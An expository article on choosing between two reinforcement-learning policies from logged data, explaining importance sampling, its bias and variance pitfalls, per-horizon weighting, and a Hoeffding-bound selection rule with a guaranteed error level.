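# Choosing the Better of Two Policies from Logged Data with a Bounded Chance of Error

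## Two policies, one log, and importance sampling

Off-policy policy selection is the problem of deciding which of several policies is best using data that a different policy produced. A policy is a rule, usually partly random, by which an agent picks its actions. The problem is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards how to make sequences of decisions. It arises when two learning algorithms propose different policies for the same task, or when an algorithm's policy competes with one that a human expert designed. Off-policy methods try to find the better policy from existing data alone, whereas a randomised trial would run both policies and compare the results.

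Education is a natural setting for this method because tutoring software keeps large logs of what it assigned and how students responded, while live experiments on students may be costly or raise ethical issues, as Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*. Their largest dataset, from the digital-skills platform Pix, holds almost three million interactions by 100,000 students. *HOPE* (2023) describes a smaller case, in which 1,307 students used one web-based tutor over seven semesters. The students worked through the same ten problems between a pre-test and a post-test. For six semesters the tutor picked its actions at random. In the seventh, three policies trained with reinforcement learning ran alongside the old one.

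Suppose that the staff behind such a tutor have the log of the first six semesters and want to choose between two proposed replacements, π1 and π2. They feed the log to a selection procedure, which returns π1, π2, or neither, whereas simply picking the policy with the higher score would never return neither. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017), the main source for the method, calls the third output "No Fair Comparison", where "fair" refers to the treatment of policies, not people. The staff also set an error level, δ, which is the highest probability they will accept of getting the worse policy back. A refusal to choose does not count as an error.

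A trajectory is the record of one student's complete pass through the tutor. It starts with an observation O₀, and each step t, from 1 to the trajectory's length T, adds an action Aₜ, a reward Rₜ and a new observation Oₜ. An observation is the information available to the system, such as the student's last answer, and a reward is a number that scores what happened at that step. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards in one trajectory. In the tutor that *HOPE* describes, the only reward comes at the end and is the student's normalised learning gain, so the return equals that gain.

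The value of a policy, V, is its expected return, meaning the average return over infinitely many trajectories generated by that policy. The behaviour policy, πb, was running when the system recorded the log, and π1 and π2 are the candidate policies. The staff first want to know only the sign of the gap between the candidates' values, V1 − V2.

### Reweighting the log

Averaging the returns in the log estimates the value of the behaviour policy rather than that of the candidate, which would have produced some trajectories more often and others less often. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the behaviour policy, so a trajectory that is twice as likely under the candidate counts double. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) brought this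 classical statistical technique to this setting.

The factor by which it counts is the importance weight, w: the probability of the trajectory under the candidate divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. At first sight nobody could compute this. The probability of a trajectory depends on how students react to exercises, and nobody knows those probabilities. To see why they do not matter, write hₜ₋₁ for everything on record before action Aₜ, and build up the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π one event at a time:

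P(τ | π) = P(O₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(Aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × P(Rₜ, Oₜ | hₜ₋₁, Aₜ) ]

The symbol ∏ₜ means "multiply over all steps". Two kinds of factor appear here. The π factors come from the policy, and the P factors come from the environment: how the episode begins, and what reward and observation follow a given action after a given history. The environment does not care which policy chose the action. Once the history and the action are fixed, its probabilities are the same under π and under πb, so in the ratio every P factor in the numerator meets an identical one in the denominator and the two cancel. That leaves

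w(τ) = P(τ | π) / P(τ | πb) = ∏ₜ [ π(Aₜ | hₜ₋₁) / πb(Aₜ | hₜ₋₁) ]

which is a product of per-step probability ratios. Everything in it comes from the policies themselves. For each logged action, one looks up how likely the candidate was to take it at that point and how likely the behaviour policy was, divides, and multiplies the results together. There is no model of the student anywhere. The argument also does not need the observations to reveal the true state of the environment, which is fortunate, because no tutor observes what a student actually knows. It does need the action probabilities of the behaviour policy. Doroudi and colleagues assume that these are known. Where they are not, Murphy (2025) notes in the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* that one can estimate them from the log, which is what Girard and colleagues do with their tutoring data, at the price of a further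 source of error.

Multiplying a trajectory's return by its weight gives the weighted return. The importance-sampling estimate, or IS estimate, of a candidate's value is the plain average of the weighted returns over the n trajectories in the log:

IS = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

This estimate is unbiased: its expected value is exactly V, whatever n is. The proof is short. Take one trajectory drawn from the behaviour policy, and sum over all the trajectories that could have occurred:

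E[wG] = Σ P(τ | πb) × [ P(τ | π) / P(τ | πb) ] × G(τ) = Σ P(τ | π) × G(τ) = V

The behaviour policy's probability cancels against the denominator of the weight, leaving the definition of the candidate's value. Each logged trajectory's weighted return has this expectation, so their average does too. Replacing G with 1 in the same derivation shows that the weights have expectation 1, which will be useful below.

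This proof has one gap. The first sum covers only trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce, while the candidate's value is a sum over all trajectories that the candidate can produce. The two are equal if, in every situation the candidate can reach, the behaviour policy has a non-zero probability of taking every action the candidate might take. This is the support condition. Precup and colleagues required the behaviour policy to give every action a non-zero probability in every state, but the weaker condition is enough because actions the candidate never takes don't affect its value. If a tutor never offered hints, its log has no data on what happens after a hint, so reweighting the log cannot show what a policy that gives hints would achieve.

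An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many possible logs, but its estimate from a single log can be far from the true value. Thomas (2015) gives an example in the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves around a grid of sixteen squares for at most 100 steps, the behaviour policy picks each of the four directions with equal probability, and returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The candidate's true value is 0.900, and the IS estimate from 500,000 logged trajectories was also 0.900. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, even though no actual return can exceed 1. The average was correct because a minority of very large weighted returns offset the many tiny ones. In a log of only a few trajectories, the very large ones would usually be missing.

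A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. This is the weighted importance-sampling estimate, or WIS estimate:

WIS = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of observed returns, so it can never fall outside their range. Precup and colleagues explain that it is steadier because an unlikely trajectory's enormous weight enters the denominator as well as the numerator, which largely offsets its effect. However, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the WIS estimate is the logged return, which estimates the value of the behaviour policy, not the candidate. The bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows, because the average weight approaches 1 and the WIS estimate approaches the unbiased IS estimate. WIS thus accepts some bias in return for lower variance, usually much lower, and when data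 are scarce that is often a good trade for someone who wants one accurate number. It is harder to use for someone who wants a guaranteed error rate, because the simplest guarantees apply to averages of independent, unbiased terms, and the WIS estimate, unlike the IS estimate, is not such an average.

### The two-action example

In an example small enough to work by hand, an agent takes action A or action B at each of T steps. Action A gives a reward of 1/T and B gives none, so the return is the fraction of steps on which the agent took A. The behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.5, π1 with probability 0.6, and π2 with probability 0.4, regardless of what happened before. The values are therefore V1 = 0.6 and V2 = 0.4 for every T, a gap of 0.2. The support condition holds because the behaviour policy takes both actions.

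When T = 1, half the logged trajectories consist of a single A, with return 1. Each has weight 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 under π1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 under π2. The other half consist of a single B, with weights 0.8 and 1.2, but their return is 0, so their weighted returns are also 0. On average, the IS estimate is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.6 for π1 and ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4 for π2. Both match the true values, although neither candidate policy generated the log.

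This example also shows the bias of the WIS estimate. From a log of one trajectory, WIS gives both candidates a score of 1 if the action was A and 0 if it was B. The expected estimate for each is therefore 0.5, the value of the behaviour policy, and the gap between the candidates disappears. The expected WIS estimate for π1 rises to 0.55 with two trajectories and to about 0.59 with ten. In a log of ten with six A's, the IS estimates are 0.72 and 0.48, and the WIS estimates are about 0.69 and 0.50. Neither method is clearly better on that log.

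At T = 2 there are four possible trajectories, each with probability ¼ under the behaviour policy, and the weights begin to multiply.

| Trajectory | Return | Weight under π1 | Weight under π2 | Weighted return, π1 | Weighted return, π2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B, A | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |

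The last two columns average 0.6 and 0.4, as they should, but the largest weight has risen from 1.2 to 1.44. A trajectory with k A's has weight 1.2ᵏ × 0.8ᵀ⁻ᵏ under π1. Each step contributes a ratio of at most 1.2, so the largest possible weight is 1.2ᵀ, which the all-A trajectory reaches under π1 and the all-B trajectory reaches under π2. This maximum is about 6.2 at T = 10, 9,100 at T = 50, and 83 million at T = 100.

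These candidates differ from the behaviour policy by only ten percentage points per step. By the same reasoning, the weight in any problem can be at most the largest possible one-step ratio raised to the power T. In the grid that Thomas used, the ratio can come close to 4 at each of 100 steps, and the computed ceiling on a weighted return was about 9 × 10⁵⁹. The largest weighted return in the actual data was 68.

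### What a confidence bound adds

Two estimates alone don't show how far to trust the difference between them. An estimated gap of 0.2 might come from a log so large that the true gap is almost certainly close to 0.2, or from a log of only a dozen students. A confidence bound is a procedure that uses the log to compute a margin around the estimate, with a guaranteed limit on how often the procedure fails. With a 95% guarantee, if we collected the log afresh many times and applied the procedure to each, the true gap would lie within the margin at least 95 times in 100 on average. The 95% describes the procedure over all the logs we might have collected, not the probability that the result from this particular log is right.

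Such a bound can be used directly to choose between policies. If the estimated gap is 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the plausible values run from 0.15 to 0.25. Since π1 is better throughout that range, the procedure can return it. If the margin is 0.3, the plausible values run from −0.1 to 0.5. Either policy could then be better, so the procedure returns neither. This is, in outline, the selection rule of Doroudi and colleagues.

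Thomas applied a one-sided bound of this kind to a digital marketing problem, where the value of a policy is the rate at which users click. The existing policy had an observed click rate of 0.00432. Using 100,000 trajectories and a refinement of the IS estimate, Thomas computed a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 for a proposed new policy before it had served any users. The new policy's true rate was about 0.00496, so the bound was cautious but still high enough above the existing rate to justify the change.

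More trajectories in the log shrink the margin, while a lower tolerated failure rate or a wider possible spread in the individual weighted returns enlarges it. A large maximum weight increases that spread. At T = 50 in the two-action example, the behaviour policy produces the all-A trajectory about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so no realistic log will contain it. A bound based only on the largest possible value must still allow for a missed weighted return of 9,100, which widens the margin.

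## Why the higher estimate can belong to the worse policy

The obvious way to choose between π1 and π2 is to compute the IS estimate of each value from the log and return the policy with the higher estimate, without requiring any margin. This rule can return the worse policy most of the time, even though each estimate is unbiased and their difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gap. Unbiasedness means that the difference is correct on average over many possible logs, but the choice depends only on its sign in one log. Suppose π1 is better, and its estimate minus π2's is slightly negative in nine logs out of ten and hugely positive in the tenth. The average difference can equal the true gap while the rule returns π2 nine times out of ten.

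Doroudi and colleagues give a one-step example of this pattern. The poor action always earns a reward of 0.1 and the good action always earns 1. The behaviour policy takes the good action with probability 0.1. One candidate, π1, always takes the good action, so V1 = 1. The other, π2, is the behaviour policy, so V2 = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Suppose the log holds a single trajectory. With probability 0.9, it contains the poor action, which π1 never takes, so the importance weight and the IS estimate for π1 are both 0. The weight for π2 is 1 because π2 generated the data, so its estimate is 0.1 and the rule returns π2. With probability 0.1, the log contains the good action. The weight for π1 is then 1/0.1 = 10, the estimates are 10 for π1 and 1 for π2, and the rule returns π1. The IS estimate for π1 is correct on average, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, but in 90% of logs the rule returns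 π2, which is worth about a fifth as much as π1.

As the good action becomes rarer in the log, the better policy's advantage grows, but the rule becomes less likely to choose it. When the good action's probability is 0.01, V2 drops to 0.109, the gap grows from 0.81 to 0.891, and the rule errs 99% of the time.

### Consistency and fairness

Doroudi and colleagues describe two desirable properties of a selection rule, consistency and fairness. A rule is consistent if, as the log grows without limit, it always selects the policy with the largest value. A rule is fair if, whenever it returns a policy, it is at least as likely to return the best one as any other, however small the log. With two candidates and no refusals, fairness means choosing the better policy at least half the time. The definition allows refusals, so a rule that always refuses is trivially fair. The aim is therefore a fair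 rule that returns a policy as often as possible.

Taking the higher IS estimate is consistent, as Doroudi and colleagues note, because each estimate converges to the true value. It is not fair. Let p be the probability that the behaviour policy takes the good action in the one-step example, and let the log hold n trajectories. The good action is missing from the whole log with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and whenever it is missing the rule returns π2. The rule is therefore unfair if

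(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.5, or roughly p ≤ 0.69/n,

with exact equality as the borderline case. (The 0.69 is ln 2.) At p = 0.1 six trajectories are too few, since 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and seven are enough, since 0.9⁷ = 0.48 and a single record of the good action puts π1 ahead in a log of that size. But for any n there is a p small enough to make the rule unfair. Consistency guarantees that every problem has some log size that is large enough. It does not give one size that is large enough for every problem, and the staff with a log in hand do not know which problem they have.

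In a one-step problem, p would have to be tiny for this to matter, but long trajectories routinely have tiny probabilities. Doroudi and colleagues consider a task with two actions and 50 steps in which the only valuable trajectory takes one particular action at every step. If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time, that trajectory has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and the comparison becomes fair only when the log has about 8 × 10¹⁴ trajectories (Doroudi and colleagues give the figure as over 10¹⁴). With 20 steps, it takes about 730,000.

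Using the WIS estimate does not avoid this problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) analyses a problem of the same form, with a candidate that always follows the one rewarding trajectory. Every other trajectory has weight 0, so until the rewarding one appears in the data, the WIS estimate is 0/0, which the analysis sets to 0. The estimate is exactly right after the rewarding trajectory appears once, but the number of trajectories needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

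Fairness counts how often a rule errs but not how much value each error loses, so a rule that errs more often can still lose less value. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) gives an example from a one-step benchmark. Model-based estimators picked the best candidate more often than importance weighting did under all three ways of generating the logs. Yet with a more competitive set of candidates, importance weighting lost slightly less value through its wrong choices.

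### Why IS estimates usually fall short

The one-step example is an extreme case of the pattern in Thomas's grid, where a few very large weighted returns raised the average. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports an even longer tail on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem. Across 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316.

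The two-action example has a mild version of the same problem. At T = 50, the most common kind of trajectory has 25 A's, and its weight under either candidate is 1.2²⁵ × 0.8²⁵, or about 0.36, although weights average 1. At T = 100, the figure is about 0.13. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove more generally that whenever the candidate differs from the behaviour policy, the expected logarithm of the weight falls as more ratios are multiplied together. Each ratio averages 1 under the behaviour policy, and the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average, so each ratio's logarithm averages less than 0. Each further step therefore lowers the typical weight, while the mean stays at 1.

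*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows how large a log must be to avoid this problem. In a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate requires about exp(L) trajectories, and that number is also sufficient. Here L is the average logarithm of the weight over trajectories that the candidate itself would generate. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With far fewer trajectories, the average weight in the log will very probably be below 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies this to rare-event simulation, where importance sampling with too few samples systematically underestimates because the samples whose weights make up most of the total have not yet appeared.

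For π1 in the two-action example at T = 50, exp(L) is about 3, so a few hundred trajectories are ample, even though the largest possible weight is 9,100. If a candidate instead takes one of two actions with probability 0.99, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time, L is 0.64 per step, and exp(L) is about 10²² at 80 steps and 10⁵⁵ at 200. No log will ever be that large, so both IS estimates will be far too low, and the ranking will depend on which one falls further below its policy's true value.

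### When short-sighted policies win

Doroudi and colleagues simulated a case in which the far-sighted policy loses more. An agent starts in the first of ten states in a row. Moving right advances it one state and earns nothing, except in the tenth state, where it earns 10 and leaves the agent in place. Moving left from any state earns 1 and returns the agent to the first state. Every trajectory has 200 steps, and the behaviour policy moves left or right with equal probability. The short-sighted candidate moves left with probability 0.99 and has a value of about 198. The far-sighted candidate moves right with probability 0.99 and has a value of about 1,729.

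With 1,000 logged trajectories, the short-sighted policy had the higher IS estimate around 60% of the time and the higher WIS estimate around 95% of the time. The two candidates are mirror images, so their importance weights have the same distribution, and neither is closer to the behaviour policy. Their estimates differ because the far-sighted policy earns its high return through long runs of moves to the right, which the behaviour policy seldom makes.

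A rough calculation explains both percentages. Under the far-sighted policy, each right move multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.98 and each left move multiplies it by 0.02, so a trajectory with one more right move than another weighs 99 times as much. The WIS estimate is therefore close to the return of the logged trajectory with the most right moves. Among 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps, that trajectory has about 123 right moves. Its 77 left moves earn 77, and its few visits to the end of the row add perhaps 15 on average, so the estimate is in the low nineties. The trajectory with the most left moves has about 123 left moves, which gives the short-sighted policy an estimate of about 123. Neither estimate is close to the true value, and their order is wrong except in the occasional log where the right-moving trajectory happened to stay longer in the tenth state.

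The IS estimates, by contrast, are of the order of 10⁻⁹⁵, because even the largest weights in the log are tiny. Which policy gets the higher estimate depends mainly on whether the most extreme trajectory in the log leaned left or right, and the two are nearly equally likely. When the most extreme left and right trajectories are equally extreme, the larger return usually gives the short-sighted policy the higher estimate. The 60% result therefore comes from estimates that carry almost no information about either policy's value, and should not be read as a slight bias in a method that otherwise works.

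The log contains enough information to show that moving right leads to reward. The behaviour policy collects the reward of 10 about once in every five trajectories, so 1,000 trajectories include nearly 200 examples. Doroudi and colleagues observe that a person glancing at the data would see this pattern and that a simple model fitted to the data would capture it. But importance sampling treats each trajectory as a whole and assumes almost nothing about the environment, so it cannot estimate the value of a long run of right moves by combining the shorter runs in the log.

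Mirror-image weights alone do not cause unfairness. The two-action example also has them, yet taking the higher IS estimate there is fair for every T and every n. To see this, pair each possible log with the log in which every A is replaced by B and every B by A. The two logs are equally likely under the behaviour policy. Swapping the actions swaps the candidates' weights, but trajectories with more A's than B's have both higher returns and more weight under π1. The estimated gaps (π1 minus π2) from the two logs therefore never sum to less than zero, so whenever one log favours π2, the other favours π1 by at least as much. However, a fair rule can do little better than guessing. From a single trajectory at T = 50, this one returns π1 about 44% of the time and π2 about 44% of the time, and the rest are ties.

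### When short trajectories win

In many applications, trajectories vary in length because students close the tutoring software or patients leave hospital. Doroudi and colleagues are especially worried about cases where bad policies make people leave early. If a policy sets the levels of a learning game too hard, players may quit before they have learned much, and importance sampling can then give that policy the higher estimate.

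Their simulation places the agent in a 2-step chain or an 80-step chain with equal probability. In the short chain, action X earns 1 per step and action Y earns nothing; in the long chain, these rewards are swapped. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time. The two candidate policies, πX and πY, take X and Y respectively with probability 0.99. πY is much better because the long chain offers far more reward.

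| Policy | True value | Median IS estimate | Median WIS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| πX | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| πY | 39.61 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The estimates are medians over 100 simulations. The paper gives the size of the log as 100 trajectories in one place and 1,000 in another, but both are so far below 10²² that the difference hardly matters.

The long chain contributes almost nothing to these estimates. A typical 80-step trajectory has a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁶ under either candidate, because a right and a wrong action together multiply the weight by 1.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04, and there are 40 such pairs. Half the trajectories visit the short chain, where πX earns 1.98 and πY earns 0.02, so the IS estimates are almost exactly half those values, 0.99 and 0.01. Since only these trajectories have appreciable weight, the weights add up to about n/2 instead of n, and the WIS estimates are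 twice as large as the IS estimates.

The shrinkage happens even though πY, like πX, meets the long chain half the time. Doroudi and colleagues explain that there are exponentially many long trajectories, so each has an exponentially small probability, which makes the weight of most of them exponentially small too. The missing weight belongs to a few trajectories that take Y nearly every time, which a random behaviour policy almost never produces.

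An analyst could catch this particular failure by averaging the weights, since the average should be about 1 and here is about 0.5. The usual check, which is to look at the spread of the weighted returns, would not reveal it. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard error calculated from the log for πY would be about 0.0005, even though the estimate is too low by 39.6. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the same problem in rare-event simulation, where the sampler can produce many observations with moderate weights and a well-behaved sample variance before it reaches the region where the weights are huge.

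When Doroudi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 trajectories and long chains of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps, both IS and WIS were already unfair at 20 steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) works out the large-sample variance of the WIS estimate in a simple example and finds that, although self-normalising often improves on IS, the variance still grows exponentially with trajectory length.

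### Live trials can be unfair too

The problem also occurs with on-policy data, though off-policy data make it worse. Suppose the staff run both candidates in a trial, collect n trajectories from each, and return the one with the higher average return. This is on-policy selection, and it uses no importance weights. Doroudi and colleagues show that it can still be unfair, using an example with three actions. Policy π1 always takes an action that earns r. Policy π2 earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its value is p. If r < p < 0.5, then π2 is better, but with one trajectory from each policy, π1 is selected with probability 1 − p. For r = 0.2 and p = 0.3, the worse policy is selected 70% of the time.

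The same error can occur in larger trials when r and p are smaller. With 100 trajectories from each policy, r = 0.004 and p = 0.005, π2 wins if it earns its reward at least once, but the probability that it never does is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. Importance sampling makes the difficulty more severe. For any size of log, there are decision problems in which the IS comparison is unfair although an on-policy comparison would never put the worse policy ahead, even with a single trajectory from each candidate. The one-step example with rewards of 0.1 and 1 is one of them.

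Since even an on-policy comparison can be unfair, Doroudi and colleagues ask whether value is the right standard. Under their alternative, one policy is better than another for a given n if its average return over n on-policy trajectories is more likely to be the higher of the two. This standard suits someone who wants to win an experiment of fixed size, and it makes the on-policy comparison fair by definition.

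If the better policy is defined as the one more likely to earn more, a best policy may not exist. Suppose n = 1 and there are three policies. The first earns 2 with probability 0.618 and otherwise 0. The second always earns 1. The third earns 3 with probability 0.382 and otherwise 0.5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 0.618. Doroudi and colleagues can exclude such cycles only by requiring that one policy beat the other with probability at least 0.75. Values cannot form a cycle because they are ordinary numbers, which is a good reason to keep them as the standard and look for a better way of comparing them.

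### Per-horizon weighted importance sampling

Doroudi and colleagues offer a practical repair for one source of unfairness, unequal trajectory lengths. Short trajectories win because their weights compete directly with those of long ones, so the repair stops them from competing. It sorts the log by length, computes a separate WIS estimate for each length l, and combines the results:

PHWIS = Σₗ Wₗ × [ Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ ], with both inner sums over the trajectories of length l

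This is called the per-horizon weighted importance-sampling estimate, where "horizon" means length. Within a group, every weight is a product of the same number of ratios, and anything that makes all the weights small cancels in the division. The factor Wₗ then determines how much each length counts.

Ideally Wₗ would be the probability that the candidate produces a trajectory of length l, but nobody knows that probability. If the policy has no influence on length, as with the two chains, the share of logged trajectories that have length l will do. If it does have an influence, the natural correction is to reweight those shares by the importance weights, which brings back the original fault, since long trajectories again count for almost nothing. Doroudi and colleagues therefore propose a heuristic:

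Wₗ = Σ wᵢ^(1/l) / Σ wᵢ, with the upper sum over the trajectories of length l and the lower sum over the whole log

Taking the l-th root turns the product of l ratios into a typical ratio per step, so trajectories of different lengths are on the same scale. The resulting factors need not add up to 1.

In the two-chain problem with 1,000 trajectories, the version with logged shares always picked the policy that an on-policy comparison would pick. That policy was πX when the long chain had one step and πY at every other length tested. The heuristic version did almost as well, with a small probability of error when both chains were short.

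The estimates put the two policies in the right order, but their values are far off. Within the 80-step group, the WIS estimate for each policy again follows the single most extreme trajectory. Among about 500 trajectories in this group, the one with the most Y's has about 54 Y's, and the one with the most X's has about 26 Y's. The combined estimates are therefore roughly 27 for πY and 14 for πX, while the true values are 39.61 and 1.39. The order is right because the trajectory that dominates the estimate for πY has more Y's than the one that dominates the estimate for πX.

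Doroudi and colleagues then let the first action determine the trajectory's expected length. After X, the trajectory ends with probability 0.05 at each step, so its mean length is 20 steps. After Y, the probability is 0.01 and the mean length is 100 steps. An agent that started with X earns r each time it takes X, and an agent that started with Y earns 1 each time it takes Y. The behaviour policy and the candidates choose between the actions with the same probabilities as before. The candidates have equal value at r = 5, and πY is better when r is smaller.

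Here IS and WIS were unfair at every value of r, and the per-horizon estimate with logged shares was unfair at every value except r = 1. With the true length probabilities, which are available only in simulation, the per-horizon estimate matched the on-policy comparison fairly well but made some wrong choices at r = 4. The heuristic version made some wrong choices at r = 3 and was unfair at r = 4. This repaired estimator still picked the worse policy more often than the better one at r = 4, even though the policies' values are well separated, at about 98 for πY and 78 for πX.

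Shen and colleagues object to the method because the length distribution under a candidate policy is hard to estimate, as the trouble with Wₗ suggests. They also object that sorting by length can leave very small groups, in which WIS has a large bias.

Their tests used logs of only 25 or 50 trajectories and measured how accurate the estimates were, not whether they picked the better policy. Compared with plain WIS, the per-horizon estimate cut the typical error from 24.1 to 10.7 in a simulated moon landing and from 1,086 to 901 in a pole-balancing task. In one grid world, the error was 4.7 with either method, and in another the per-horizon estimate raised it from 2.7 to 4.1. In both grid worlds, the per-horizon estimate averaged close to 0, while the true value was about 4.3.

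The choice of Wₗ matters outside simulations too. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) applied the per-horizon estimate to the intensive-care records of sepsis patients, using the logged share of each length as Wₗ. That choice is sound if treatment does not affect the length of a patient's record, which is a strong assumption in intensive care.

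Doroudi and colleagues present the per-horizon estimate as a heuristic and call for a better weighting scheme. The estimate does not reduce the preference for short-sighted policies, since all the trajectories in that simulation had the same length. They also give no theorem about how often it picks the worse policy. For that they turn to rules that can return neither policy. One checks whether a fair comparison is possible before comparing the policies. The other, which they call safe selection, limits the probability of returning the worse policy.

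## The selection rule and its error bound

A selection rule is safe at error level δ if its probability of returning the worse policy is at most δ, whatever the policies' true values. This probability is taken over all the logs the behaviour policy might have produced. The definition adapts a guarantee from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, in which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum value and kept the probability of returning a policy below it to at most δ. Safe selection replaces that fixed minimum with the other candidate's value, so both values being compared are unknown.

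The limit covers all logs together, including those for which the rule makes no choice. Doroudi and colleagues note that a safe rule can therefore return the worse policy more often than the better one, provided that it rarely returns either. For example, a rule that returned the worse policy in 4% of logs, the better one in 1%, and neither in 95% would be safe at δ = 0.05, although four out of five of its choices would be wrong. Safety is weaker than fairness in this sense, but the fair rule in the same paper requires the user to guess the size of the gap in advance, and safety does not.

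### The rule step by step

The safe rule is Algorithm 2 in the paper. Its inputs are the log of n trajectories, the two candidates π1 and π2, the error level δ and four other numbers. The weights w1max and w2max are the largest importance weights that any trajectory could have under π1 and π2, respectively. The returns V1max and V2max are the largest that π1 and π2, respectively, could produce in a single trajectory.

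1. For each trajectory i, compute the weighted return under each candidate and subtract: Dᵢ = w1ᵢGᵢ − w2ᵢGᵢ.
2. Average these differences over the log. The result, D̄, equals the IS estimate for π1 minus the IS estimate for π2.
3. Compute the range, ω = w1max × V1max + w2max × V2max.
4. Compute the margin, β = ω × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).
5. If D̄ > β, return π1. If D̄ < −β, return π2. Otherwise, return "No Fair Comparison".

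The formula for ω assumes that no return is below 0. Learning gains can be negative, so the tutor's staff would first add a constant to every return, which raises both values equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The first part of Dᵢ then lies between 0 and w1max × V1max and the second between 0 and w2max × V2max, so Dᵢ lies between −w2max × V2max and w1max × V1max, an interval of width ω.

The user has to work out these maxima from the policies rather than take the largest values in the log, because an ω based on observed weights would usually be too small and the guarantee would no longer hold. For the mountain-car problem, Thomas and colleagues searched for the state and action with the largest one-step ratio and assumed that this ratio could recur at every step. If ω is overestimated, the guarantee still holds but the margin is wider. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018)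 notes that sometimes no finite ω exists. For example, if both policies draw a continuous action from a normal distribution and the candidate's distribution is wider, the ratio grows without limit as the action becomes more extreme.

In the one-step example where choosing the policy with the higher IS estimate failed 90% of the time, the largest weights are 10 for π1 and 1 for π2, and the largest return is 1, so ω = 11. With one trajectory and δ = 0.05, the margin is 14.9. The difference D̄ can only be −0.1 or 9, both smaller in magnitude than the margin, so the safe rule never selects a policy.

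### Hoeffding's inequality

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded terms is likely to stray from its expectation. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the version for sums, and dividing by n turns it into one for averages. If D₁, …, Dₙ are independent and each lies in an interval of width ω, then for any t > 0

P( D̄ − E[D̄] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2nt² / ω² )

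and the same limit applies to the probability that D̄ falls short of its expectation by t or more.

The proof works with the exponential of the deviation. A non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c (Markov's inequality). Together with independence, this gives, for any s > 0,

P( D̄ − E[D̄] ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−snt) × ∏ᵢ E[ exp( s(Dᵢ − E[Dᵢ]) ) ]

By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor in the product is at most exp(s²ω²/8), so the right-hand side is at most exp(−snt + ns²ω²/8). This bound is smallest at s = 4t/ω², where it equals exp(−2nt²/ω²).

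The lemma uses only the width of the interval, so a log in which nearly every difference is close to zero gets the same margin as one in which the differences are spread out to both ends. In Thomas and colleagues' mountain-car problem, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion. Even with 100,000 trajectories, the one-sided Hoeffding bound put the candidate's value above −5,831,000 with 95% confidence, although returns on that problem always lie between 0 and 1.

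### The guarantee and its proof

Setting exp(−2nt²/ω²) equal to γ and solving for t gives t = ω√(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), the margin that fails with probability at most γ on one side. When γ = δ/2, this margin equals β.

Theorem 6.4 of the paper states that the rule is safe at level δ for any δ up to 0.5. The trajectories in the log are independent, so the differences Dᵢ are too, and since IS estimates are unbiased, each Dᵢ has expectation V1 − V2. Hoeffding's inequality then applies on both sides. D̄ exceeds the gap by β or more with probability at most δ/2, and falls short of it by β or more with probability at most δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither happens, and

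D̄ − β < V1 − V2 < D̄ + β

The rule cannot return the worse policy when both inequalities hold. If it returns π1, then D̄ − β is above 0, so the gap is positive and π1 is better. If it returns π2, then D̄ + β is below 0, so the gap is negative and π2 is better. The rule can therefore err only if at least one of the inequalities fails, which has probability at most δ.

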